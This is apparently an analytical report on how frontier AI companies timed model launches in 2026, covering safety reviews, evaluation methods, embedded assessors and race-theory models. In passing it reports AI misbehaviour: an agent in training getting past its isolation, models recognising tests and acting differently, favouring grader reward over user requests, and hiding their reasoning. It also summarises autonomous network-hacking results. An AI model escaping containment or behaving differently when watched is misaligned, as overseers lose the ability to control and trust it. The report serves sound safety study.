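Carbon's better behaviour does not fill this gap, because the improvements came before the staged release began and Google had announced them by 28 October. Google reported that Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as Argon, and that serious alerts about misaligned behaviour in its internal coding systems had fallen by almost 80%. If the 80% is also a comparison with Argon, then Argon, which Google had judged fit for the public two weeks earlier, had been setting off about five times as many serious alerts as Carbon.

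Argon's interval was also exactly 13 days. If the length of a review depends on its findings, it should vary between models, and Carbon was clearly more capable than Argon. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, gave Carbon 59 points on its general index and Argon 50. The equal intervals therefore suggest that Google planned a fixed period of about two weeks. With only two launches, the match could easily be a coincidence, and Google could still have extended a fixed period if the defenders had found something alarming.

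Limited computing power could be another reason for the wait, since Carbon uses a lot of it. In *Two Hours of Carbon*, paddo (2026) ran the model on real programming tasks the morning after the public launch and used up the quota of a $99.99 monthly plan in about two hours, with 13 runs finished and four cut off partway. Google attributes Carbon's results partly to the model using more tokens than Argon does. A company short of chips would have good reason to release such a model to a few hundred organisations first.

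Competition may have influenced when Google ended the wait. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, replacing Carbon at the top of the index, and Google opened access to Carbon the next day. Google had probably chosen the date before it saw Fable, because a launch across several products would be difficult to prepare overnight. But it could have known from rumours or its own forecasts that a rival was about to launch.

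This last stage therefore delayed the public launch by at most 13 days, and possibly not at all. Reviews before 28 October could have caused a separate delay that nobody outside Google can see. Google staff had been testing Carbon since at least 9 October, 32 days before its public release, and Google said its teams had let the model run for days at a time.

Early access to Argon began well before its announcement. On 19 August, 55 days before the public release, the security company Wiz used Argon to find flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites. Because Google agreed to buy Wiz in 2025, it is hard to say whether this was a staged release or internal deployment. The answer would matter for any rule that treats the two differently.

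Google's safety reporting had improved since Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published the day Argon opened to the public, sets out Google's approach to the model's safety. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), dated the same month, runs to more than 90 pages. It covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and includes tests by outside organisations. It also examines whether the model recognised tests or deliberately did badly on them. The report found that Argon automated some parts of AI research but did not significantly speed it up from start to finish.

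Carbon had no technical report when Google announced it. paddo noted that Google's model card describes Carbon as "based on Gemini 4 Argon". That could explain how Google reviewed a second frontier model so soon after the first, because testers could reuse their methods and concentrate on what had changed. This shortcut is reasonable for dangers that grow slowly but riskier for cyberattacks, the area in which Google said Carbon had improved most.

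### OpenAI's eleven days

The clearest halt of 2026 was at OpenAI, which is not one of the four companies, and came before any launch decision. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, the day an agent in training got past its isolation, and resumed on 1 October. It disclosed the halt in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

The procedure worked, but not as planned. A monitor's warning led to the halt when no scheduled review was due, since the model was still in the research stage. OpenAI has cut frontier training off from the live internet and now has its strongest models continually test their own containment. These changes are bigger than any Google has described for Carbon's 13 days, and they also apply to later models.

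OpenAI's own account is the main source. The company had some interest in presenting the episode as proof of its caution, but it also had to admit that its isolation measures had failed and that staff had been slow to stop the work. Those admissions are more credible because companies rarely invent embarrassing failures.

An 11-day halt in training can delay a product by more or less than 11 days. If a model was due to finish post-training on 20 October but the chips to serve it would not be available until 15 November, the halt could have no effect on the release date. If the engineers had to repeat part of the training in the new, isolated environment, the delay could be much longer than 11 days. OpenAI certainly lost research time on expensive hardware, which is a sign that it took the incident seriously, whether or not customers noticed.

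Google, Microsoft and Meta also train models that can use tools and write code, so they could face a similar failure. Microsoft's framework explicitly provides for pausing development. OpenAI's monitors noticed the model's behaviour, and the company chose to stop and then to tell the public. If another company missed any one of these steps, outsiders would see no sign of an incident.

### Ergo and Muse Wonder

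Amazon released Ergo as an open-weights model on 1 December 2026, the day it introduced the model, and had not announced a launch date in advance. Its launch post emphasised that customers could run Ergo on their own hardware and customise it with their own data. Amazon's framework promises information about safety tests at launch, but much of the post covers benchmark scores for coding and office work, which can't show whether safety tests changed Ergo or its release date.

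The features that appeal to customers also remove most of Amazon's options after release. Google could give Carbon to defenders, watch how they used it, and add safeguards for everyone else. Amazon can monitor use and add safeguards only for customers who use Ergo through its own cloud. Someone who runs a private copy can train it to stop refusing requests, and Amazon would not see the result. Because versions without safeguards will exist, a useful review of Ergo had to test one.

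Ergo arguably added little danger, because Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weights model, was already available and did better on several public tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests long command-line tasks, Kimi scored 63.3% and Ergo 46.2%. On a similar test for scientific work, Kimi scored 35.7% and Ergo 21.3%, both far behind GPT-6 Astra's 67.9%. If those results are a fair guide, an attacker who wanted the most capable open model would not have chosen Ergo.

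The argument is weaker for attackers who care about speed and cost. On Amazon's private software tasks, Ergo was faster and slightly cheaper than Kimi and solved more of the tasks, so it isn't weaker at everything. Someone searching thousands of systems for security holes might prefer the cheaper model even if it fails more often. A careful review would have compared the two models on dangerous tasks, since scores on ordinary programming are only a rough substitute.

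A company can stage the release of an open-weights model by running it as a service first. Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, and by November an outside company was selling access to Muse Spark Open, one of the open-weights models in Amazon's comparison. Staging gives a developer months of evidence about misuse before it releases the weights, which it can't undo. If Amazon had done this with Ergo, it would have lost some of the attention that a new open model attracts, and rivals might have overtaken Ergo in the meantime.

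It is harder to tell whether safety review affected the release date of Meta's Muse Wonder, which came out in October 2026. The report that Meta's framework requires for each release can show which tests Meta ran and how it rated the model, but outsiders would also need to know when Meta's managers first wanted to launch.

Outside evaluators found that Muse Spark often recognised when it was being tested. Meta looked into the finding and launched the model anyway, so the review produced information but may not have affected the launch date. By contrast, Behemoth missed its reported release dates because of weak performance, and safety review is not known to have played a role.

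### Delays that stay quiet

Counting the cases in each group would not give a reliable rate, because a review that worked smoothly would leave much less public evidence. Outsiders learned about the Indian test because people familiar with it talked, and about WizardLM-2 because the model disappeared after its public release. If Microsoft privately planned to launch a model on 3 March, found on 20 February that it gave hackers useful help, and launched a corrected version on 14 April, the public would see an ordinary April launch.

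Companies have several reasons not to announce a safety delay. Attackers would learn where the model had been weak, and the same attacks might work on similar models. Customers waiting for the product might worry, and rivals would learn that they had six more weeks. Listed companies also have to consider how investors would react to a delay that nobody had noticed.

Google and OpenAI announced some of their restrictions in 2026, partly because they could not have hidden them. Google could hardly have kept Carbon secret once outside defenders were using it, and other customers could see that they had not received it. Public cases are therefore more likely to involve staged releases, open mistakes and staff disputes than a quiet postponement before anyone outside the company has heard of the model.

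A company could record its planned launch date when testing begins, log each later change and the reason for it, and let an independent evaluator compare these records with the actual release date. This could expose some of these delays without revealing technical secrets. Even the best-documented cases here don't include the launch date planned at the start of testing.

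## How long models are tested and what further testing finds

Outsiders rarely learn when a company planned to launch a model or how long it tested the model. The table compares ten launches by Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon in 2025 and 2026. "Missing" means the information is not in readily available public sources, though the company may have published it elsewhere.

| Model | Announced | Open to the public | System card or safety report | Outside testers | Longest outside access |
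|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | Experimental version within days; general availability 17 June | Card 16 April; full report 17 June | Missing | Missing |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick (Meta) | 5 April 2025 | 5 April | 5 April | Missing | Missing |
| MAI-1-preview (Microsoft) | August 2025 | Public testing from August; general availability missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
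| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Early 2026; day missing | Missing | By 3 June 2026; day missing | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Between two and three weeks |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 8 April 2026 | 8 April | By 3 June 2026; day missing | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI, Handshake AI, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design | Missing |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft) | 2026; day missing | Missing | 2026; day missing | Independent red team; names missing | Missing |
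| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 30 September 2026 | 13 October | October 2026; day missing | Several organisations; names missing | Missing |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | October 2026; day missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 28 October 2026 | 10 November | Card by mid-November; day missing | US government; others missing | Missing |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 1 December 2026 | 1 December | Missing | Missing | Missing |

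Six of the ten launches have exact dates for both announcement and general access. Among these, Meta and Amazon opened their models on the day they announced them, Google opened Argon and Carbon 13 days after announcing them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro became generally available 84 days after its announcement. The 84-day gap is weak evidence of caution, because the public already had the "experimental" version.

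Among the models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, only Gemini 3.1 Pro has a figure for how long outside testing lasted. Google gave it in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The figure is the longest continuous access that any one tester had, so the others may have had less. OpenAI gave the same answer for GPT-5.5. Meta named eight outside organisations that worked on Muse Spark but left the question about the length of testing blank. The testers' names and the length of their access are missing for the three launches by Microsoft and Amazon.

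Testers can also learn more in two weeks at one company than at another, depending on the access they get. Meta gave at least one tester a version of Muse Spark that it had not trained to refuse harmful requests. Google switched off the safety filters around Gemini 3.1 Pro that were relevant to each tester's subject, but this did not remove any refusals the model had learned in training. Testers with access like Meta's can spend their time measuring what the model can do instead of trying to get past its refusals. Google also told the institute that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety evaluations, and that the model card did not mention them.

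### Why the announcement date is a poor starting point

Testing can begin weeks before an announcement. Wiz was using Argon 42 days before Google announced it, and Google's staff were trying Carbon at least 19 days before its announcement. OpenAI published its first conclusions about Astra's hacking abilities while Astra was still "an upcoming model".

Companies also test unfinished versions, so a model's announcement and release dates don't show how long it was tested. OpenAI gave outside testers early copies of GPT-5.5 as well as the versions it was considering for launch. If two companies each announce a model on 1 March and release it on 14 March, but one began testing early copies in December and the other on 25 February, the first had more than two months for testing and the second had 17 days.

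A start date would still not show how many people worked on the tests or whether they worked continuously. To compare two reviews, an outsider would need the dates, the staff, the number of test runs and the version of the model. None of the ten launches has a public record of all four.

### What the scorecards measure

Two groups outside the industry compare companies more systematically. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June from system cards, policies, news reports, benchmark results and a survey that five companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, each in the areas they knew best. They could choose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

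| Area | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C | C- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C- | D+ |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | D+ |
| Overall, out of 4.3 | 2.66 | 2.01 | 1.32 |

Anthropic had the highest overall score of the nine companies. The institute chose companies mainly by how their models ranked on a public leaderboard in April, so the absence of Microsoft and Amazon is not a judgement on their safety work.

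One objection to such an index is that a company that tests carefully but publishes little can score below one that tests less but describes its testing well. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades don't certify how safely a model performs in use. The institute largely accepts the objection. It can't verify what companies report, and finds it hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice.

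The objection doesn't apply to the whole index, because the grades for current harms draw on tests of the models themselves. On HELM Safety, a set of five tests from Stanford University, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.87 out of 1 and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.96. No result was available for Muse Spark. But these tests mostly check whether a model refuses harmful requests and avoids bias, so a model can score well and still be capable of a serious cyberattack.

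The gaps the index identifies in company practices are more useful than its ranking. The institute found no mention of outside experts checking whether any of the nine companies' own safety evaluations were accurate and well designed. The companies much more often hire people to attack their models, which is different from having someone check the company's conclusions.

The other scorecard, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, measures only openness. In the 2025 edition, Amazon and Google scored zero on basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Meta finished in the bottom half overall, even though it had published its models' weights. The objection about measuring paperwork has less force here, because this index is supposed to measure paperwork, but a high score wouldn't show that a model was safe.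 Some of the results are out of date, since Amazon has now published Ergo's size.

### What more attempts reveal

Reviewers who are short of time may have to run each test fewer times. In hacking tests, they could then miss something a model can do, because a model often fails at a task several times before it succeeds.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with no active defenders. In April 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best, Claude Opus 4.6.

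If Mythos's true chance of success was 30% on each attempt, a single run would have had a 70% chance of failing. Three runs would all have failed about 34% of the time, and ten runs less than 3% of the time. A reviewer who could do only one run might have reported that no model could complete the attack.

The length of each run also affects what a test finds. The institute let the models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt and recorded their progress throughout. A test that stopped at 10 million tokens would have missed any later steps. For some older models, the institute had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million, so there is less evidence about how those models perform in longer runs.

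Small samples can also mislead in the other direction. A later version of Mythos completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. This was twice the earlier version's success rate, but two equally good models would produce a gap this large in the newer one's favour almost one time in five. The later version's 3 successes in 10 attempts on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial system that no earlier model had beaten, are better evidence of improvement.

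Evidence from the Future of Life Institute shows that companies use different numbers of attempts in their own tests. On hacking challenges, Anthropic measured Opus 4.7's success on a single attempt, averaged over ten trials. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 credit for solving a challenge within 12 attempts, and Meta reported Muse Spark's results for anything from one to 30 attempts. A model with a 5% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt would score 5% by the first method, about 46% with 12 attempts and about 79% with 30, so a reader comparing the scores might think they came from very different models.

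The tools a model can use also affect its test results. Meta let Muse Spark install extra software during its hacking tests and shortened the record of long tasks so that the model could keep working. Without such help, tests can understate what a determined attacker could do with the model, because the attacker would improve the set-up.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security company Irregular, compares two OpenAI models on real software and hardware. The success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and on hard ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. On a separate set of 22 short tasks, Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved 20 "at least once". Counting a task as solved after one success is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but it doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed.

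These experiments vary the model, the number of attempts or the computing budget, but not how long experts have to review a model. No company appears to have published an experiment comparing what expert teams find in the same model after, say, one week and six weeks. The claim that a longer review finds more therefore rests partly on common sense.

Some tests take too long to fit into a short review. Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomised trial to see whether chatbots, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped beginners with physical laboratory work more than the internet alone did. Researchers running such a trial have to recruit people and give them time to do the experiments. The Future of Life Institute assessed a flagship model from each of nine companies. None of the companies reported a trial of this kind for that model, although some had taken part in trials of earlier models.

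### A finding that expired in months

By December 2026, The Last Ones was no longer hard enough, and the AI Security Institute had built tougher test networks. The hardest was Zero Energy, a simulated company with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released broadly in July, never succeeded.

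GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a technical fault unrelated to the model stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Twelve runs are a small sample, but chance is an unlikely explanation for GPT-6.2 Astra's result, because a model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12.

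The test conditions favoured the model because OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) concludes that the test doesn't show that a user of the public version could break into a real company. The test does show what the model can do if someone gets past the safeguards or steals the parameters. No human helped, and the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

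The speed of progress surprised the institute, AFP reported in Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). In April, its experts reported the first success against a small, weakly defended network. Less than eight months later, two models could reliably break into a much better protected one.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is still a valid finding about that model under those conditions, but the broader conclusion that a leading model couldn't carry out such an attack no longer holds. Companies that rely on an earlier model's results to shorten the review of its successor risk missing this kind of change. Microsoft plans to repeat its general benchmarks on a released model at least every six months, but GPT-6 Astra arrived less than six months after GPT-5.6 Sol.

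It is unclear whether the institute ran the test before OpenAI released the models. The results came out after both models were public, but the institute could have run the test earlier. OpenAI had done some testing of its own by August, when it slowed Astra over cyber risk. The December results support that caution, but they can't show whether the institute's work affected the launch.

Because the successful runs were fast, even a short review can find some dangers. If a model succeeds nearly every time, a tester with the right simulation can discover this in an afternoon. Building the simulation takes longer, and the institute did it with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A one-week review with well-prepared tests may therefore find more than a one-month review that starts from nothing, though it would still tend to miss a danger that appears in one run out of a hundred.

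### When a model recognises the test

More test runs don't help if the model behaves differently during tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI in which models' awareness of evaluation and oversight changed their behaviour. In another experiment by Apollo and OpenAI, models could increasingly favour what a grader seemed to reward over what the user had asked for as reinforcement learning went on. Muse Spark often recognised Apollo's tests, so the problem also affects the four big companies.

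Extra testing time may not reveal how often a model deceives users if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model deceives its user in 5% of the situations it takes to be real and 0.5% of those it recognises as tests, and that it recognises 80% of tests. Testers would see deception in 1.4% of cases. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would give them a more precise estimate of 1.4%, but the rate in real use would still be 5%.

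Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, read the model's written reasoning for signs that it identified the scenario as a possible test, or study records of real work inside the company. The last two require access that ordinary customers don't have. The written reasoning can also be unreliable, since employees at OpenAI and Anthropic have said that some advanced models hide or misstate their reasoning.

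In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research adds that tests of a nearly finished model miss what happens inside the company before release. Outsiders who tested only the final version could not have caught the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo would gain from more demand for embedded evaluators, but the timing of that incident supports its argument.

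### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, both companies began to let outside assessors work on their premises. Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes reported that the team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). According to Boero, Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive information (*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

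Three weeks later, METR published its first assessment under the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR wrote that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but readers have to trust METR's judgement because they can't examine the evidence. METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected important findings.

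OpenAI followed on 16 November with narrower agreements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors, during training, testing and internal use. Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its access. Transluce will have six weeks on site to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

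In September, Sam Altman pledged employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors and the questions they would study, but judged that the pilot didn't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI calls the pilot a first phase, so it may widen access later.

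Neither Apollo's four topics nor Transluce's assignment covers how OpenAI sets launch dates, so the assessors could show that a test was weak or that a model misbehaved during training without learning whether managers had shortened a review to meet a deadline.

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta don't appear to have announced anything similar by early December. Google and Meta came closest in a pilot earlier in the year, when they joined Anthropic and OpenAI in giving METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Microsoft and Amazon did not take part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed the risk that AI agents used inside the participating companies would act against their developers' wishes. The assessment covered the 28 days from 16 February to 16 March.

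## What theory predicts when rivals learn about each other's models

METR saw four companies' internal models in confidence, but a company's rivals can read a press leak about its models. If they respond by cutting safety work, a leak that informs the public could also make the next launch more dangerous. No company appears to have published data that would measure this effect, but economists and AI researchers have modelled it. Much of their work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

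### A race between two teams

In the model, teams compete to build a powerful AI first. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of capability minus s wins. The winner's s is also the chance that its AI works safely. If the winner chose 0.4, there is a 60% chance of a disaster that hurts every team.

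A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", the share of the value a team loses when someone else wins. A team with an e of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an e of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − D. It would then get almost s − D, compared with (1 − e) × s if it let the leader win. Undercutting the leader pays if:

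s − D > (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s > D/e

The leader can therefore hold its safety at D/e, up to a maximum of 1, before the follower gains by cutting its own.

With e = 0.5 and a lead of D = 0.2, the leader can hold its safety level s at 0.4. To overtake, the follower would have to drop its own level to 0.2. Winning at that level is worth 0.2 to the follower, the same as losing (0.5 × 0.4). If the leader tried 0.6, the follower could win with a level just under 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 it would get from losing. If the lead is only 0.1, the leader's s falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%.

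Armstrong and colleagues state the same formula without this algebra. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, derive it as a special case of a more general model. The numbers are not forecasts, because nobody can measure D between Google and Anthropic on this scale, but the formula is useful for predicting that a smaller known lead means less safety.

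### When more information raises the danger

Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases. In each, a team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

In the first case, teams don't even know their own capability, so each of two teams expects to win half the time. A small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The same cut also adds risk, which lowers the team's expected payoff by ε/2. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(2e).

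In the second case, each team knows only its own capability, x, and chooses s = x/(1 + e), so weaker teams take more risk. In the third case, all teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader chooses s = D/e.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | No information | Own capability only | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
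| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Teams that learn their own capability are never safer than teams that know nothing, and are usually less safe. Learning about the rival as well can increase or reduce safety. At e = 0.5, full information is safer than knowing only one's own capability when μ is below about 1.67, and more dangerous when μ is above that. At e = 1, full information is never safer. The paper's conclusion that extra information increases the risk is too broad for teams that already know their own capability and then learn about the rival, as the paper acknowledges in its detailed discussion.

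When teams know only their own capability, the winner takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. When teams know each other's capability too, the winner takes large risks if the two are closely matched. As μ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are closely matched.

Companies test their own models constantly, so a leak about a rival moves them from something like the second case towards the third. With full information, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the chance of disaster also rises with the number of teams, from 42% with two to 72% with six.

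### What a leak changes

A leader with a capability of 0.9 and an e of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.6 if it knows nothing about its rival. If a newspaper then reveals that the rival's capability is 0.8, the lead is only 0.1, and the leader cuts its safety level to 0.2. If the newspaper had instead reported a rival capability of 0.5, the lead would have been 0.4, and the leader could have raised its safety level to 0.8. A lead of 0.3 would have left the safety level at 0.6.

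This assumes that both teams read the story and know that the other has read it. Under the same formulas, if only the follower, at 0.8, learns about the leader, it can win by cutting its safety from 0.53 to just under 0.5. If only the leader learns about the follower, it can raise its safety to almost 0.63 and still win. In this example, a public story about a close race does much more damage than a private tip to either team.

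False leaks can be worse. If the newspaper reports that the rival is at 0.8 when it is actually at 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 when it could have chosen 0.8, which raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 80%. Underestimating a rival is less dangerous in this model. If the rival is at 0.8 but the leader believes it is at 0.5 and chooses a safety level of 0.8, a rival that knows the truth can win with a safety level just under 0.7, and the chance of disaster is only about 30%.

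Real leaks about AI models are usually much less precise. A parameter count, such as the one reported for Olympus, is a weak guide to capability. A large count can make a rival look stronger than it is, and overestimating a rival is more dangerous than underestimating it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their theory with a false signal from the Cold War. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the United States would give up the race. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build missiles of its own. By 1961, when the Americans learned of their mistake, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, it is not an independent test of their theory.

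A rumour set off a similar rush in AI in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard on 1 September that others had solved two of mathematics' most famous open problems. It set its newest internal model to work on those still open, and 88 hours later its agents had solved one about the motion of fluids. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that the solution cost "millions of dollars". Altman said that OpenAI had started after hearing that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem.

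The rumour was partly wrong, because a mathematician and an Anthropic employee had solved a related problem, not the one OpenAI thought they had. OpenAI says it kept the same strict monitoring and isolation throughout. If so, the rumour changed how fast OpenAI worked and how much it spent, but not its safety level. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer can speed up only by cutting safety, but a rich company can also do so by buying more computing power.

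### Luck, waiting and the size of the gap

The strongest team can lose through bad luck, so Emery-Xu and colleagues drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. They add "decisiveness", which measures how strongly a lead affects the chance of winning. At a decisiveness of 0, the race is a coin toss. At 6, a score 0.1 higher than the rival's gives a 65% chance of winning, and at 50 it gives more than 99%.

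When a small lead almost guarantees victory, close rivals who know about each other cut safety sharply. When luck matters more, they gain less by cutting safety, and public information becomes safer than private information because teams that know they are far apart can compete less hard. In the main example, with e = 0.9, the switch comes when decisiveness, or how strongly a lead determines the winner, is about 6. A leak is therefore most dangerous when rivals follow a well-understood route and small advantages decide the result, but it could improve safety in an earlier, more uncertain phase.

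Another version of the theoretical model drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each side benefits less from its own care, so it takes less care. This version fits the industry better because an unreleased language model can do harm inside the company that built it, whoever launches first.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) replace the assumption that teams choose once and then race with a model in which players learn more each period and can deploy their best technology, deploy a weaker but better-understood version, or wait. A leader with a large lead is not always safe in this model, because the follower may gamble if enmity is high and it has a decent chance of winning with the technology it already has. Closing the gap then makes the race safer, since the follower can compete without taking such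 a large risk. If enmity is moderate or the follower is too weak, the follower waits, and closing the gap increases the danger, as in the older model.

A leak that helps a follower catch up could therefore lead it to take more risks or fewer. Amazon seems unlikely to gamble out of desperation, since it earns money from selling other companies' models. A company that depended on one model and was running out of money would be more likely to do so.

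Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology slightly safer can increase the overall risk. In their example with e = 0.3, all players deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20%, a follower may decide to wait. An improvement from 18% to 16% could therefore lead a follower to deploy when it would otherwise have waited, so news that a rival has solved part of a safety problem isn't necessarily reassuring.

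### When several companies can win

The race in *Racing to the Precipice* ends with one winner, but the AI industry has no obvious finish line. Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Gemini 4 Carbon within two weeks of Carbon's announcement, and Google still had a product to sell. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) suggests that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. If so, losing one round does a company less harm, which means a lower e. With a lead of 0.1, lowering e from 0.5 to 0.2 would raise the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.5.

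Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that the advantage of going first can cause premature launches, but that firms may also prefer to wait and learn from a rival's experience. The assumption that only one company wins would become more realistic if AI greatly speeds up AI research, because a small lead could then grow until others can't catch up.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that coexist and earn profits as long as no disaster happens. Each can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger starts when the more capable firm gets ahead of it. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, only slowing down is stable, because a disaster would end both firms' profits. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can last, depending on what each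 firm expects the other to do.

In this model, secrecy makes breaking a shared slowdown more tempting, because a firm that can hide its progress until launch can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Firms use information about rivals to check whether they are still holding back, whereas in the older model a follower uses it to decide how far to cut its safety.

But faster news does not always help. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops developing can't start again, and its rival learns that it has stopped only after a delay. If the delay is very long, both firms may keep developing until disaster. If it is shorter, a firm that stops can expect its rival to follow soon, but each firm also has more reason to let the other stop first.

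More competitors and bigger prizes can still push firms to move faster. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect to be worse off from reaching the goal.

### Customers, courts and shares in rivals

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, question whether a company gains as much from cutting safety as a simple race model implies. Customers may avoid a product that fails, courts may award damages, and regulators may impose stricter rules. They point to the drug industry, where being first is valuable but companies don't usually compete by abandoning safety tests. They attribute this to law and the market, which make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause.

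A legal minimum can raise safety at more than just the most careless company. With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader in the original model chooses a safety level of 0.2. If the law required at least 0.7, the follower could not go lower, so the leader could choose 0.8 and still win. California's law currently holds each company only to the standards it writes into its own framework.

These incentives are weakest for the most serious harms, because many victims would not be customers and a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets. Askell and colleagues therefore also list conditions that help companies cooperate: trust, large shared gains from cooperating, small losses if a rival breaks its word, small gains from cheating, and a bad outcome for everyone if cooperation fails. A leak can build or destroy trust by revealing whether a rival kept a promise.

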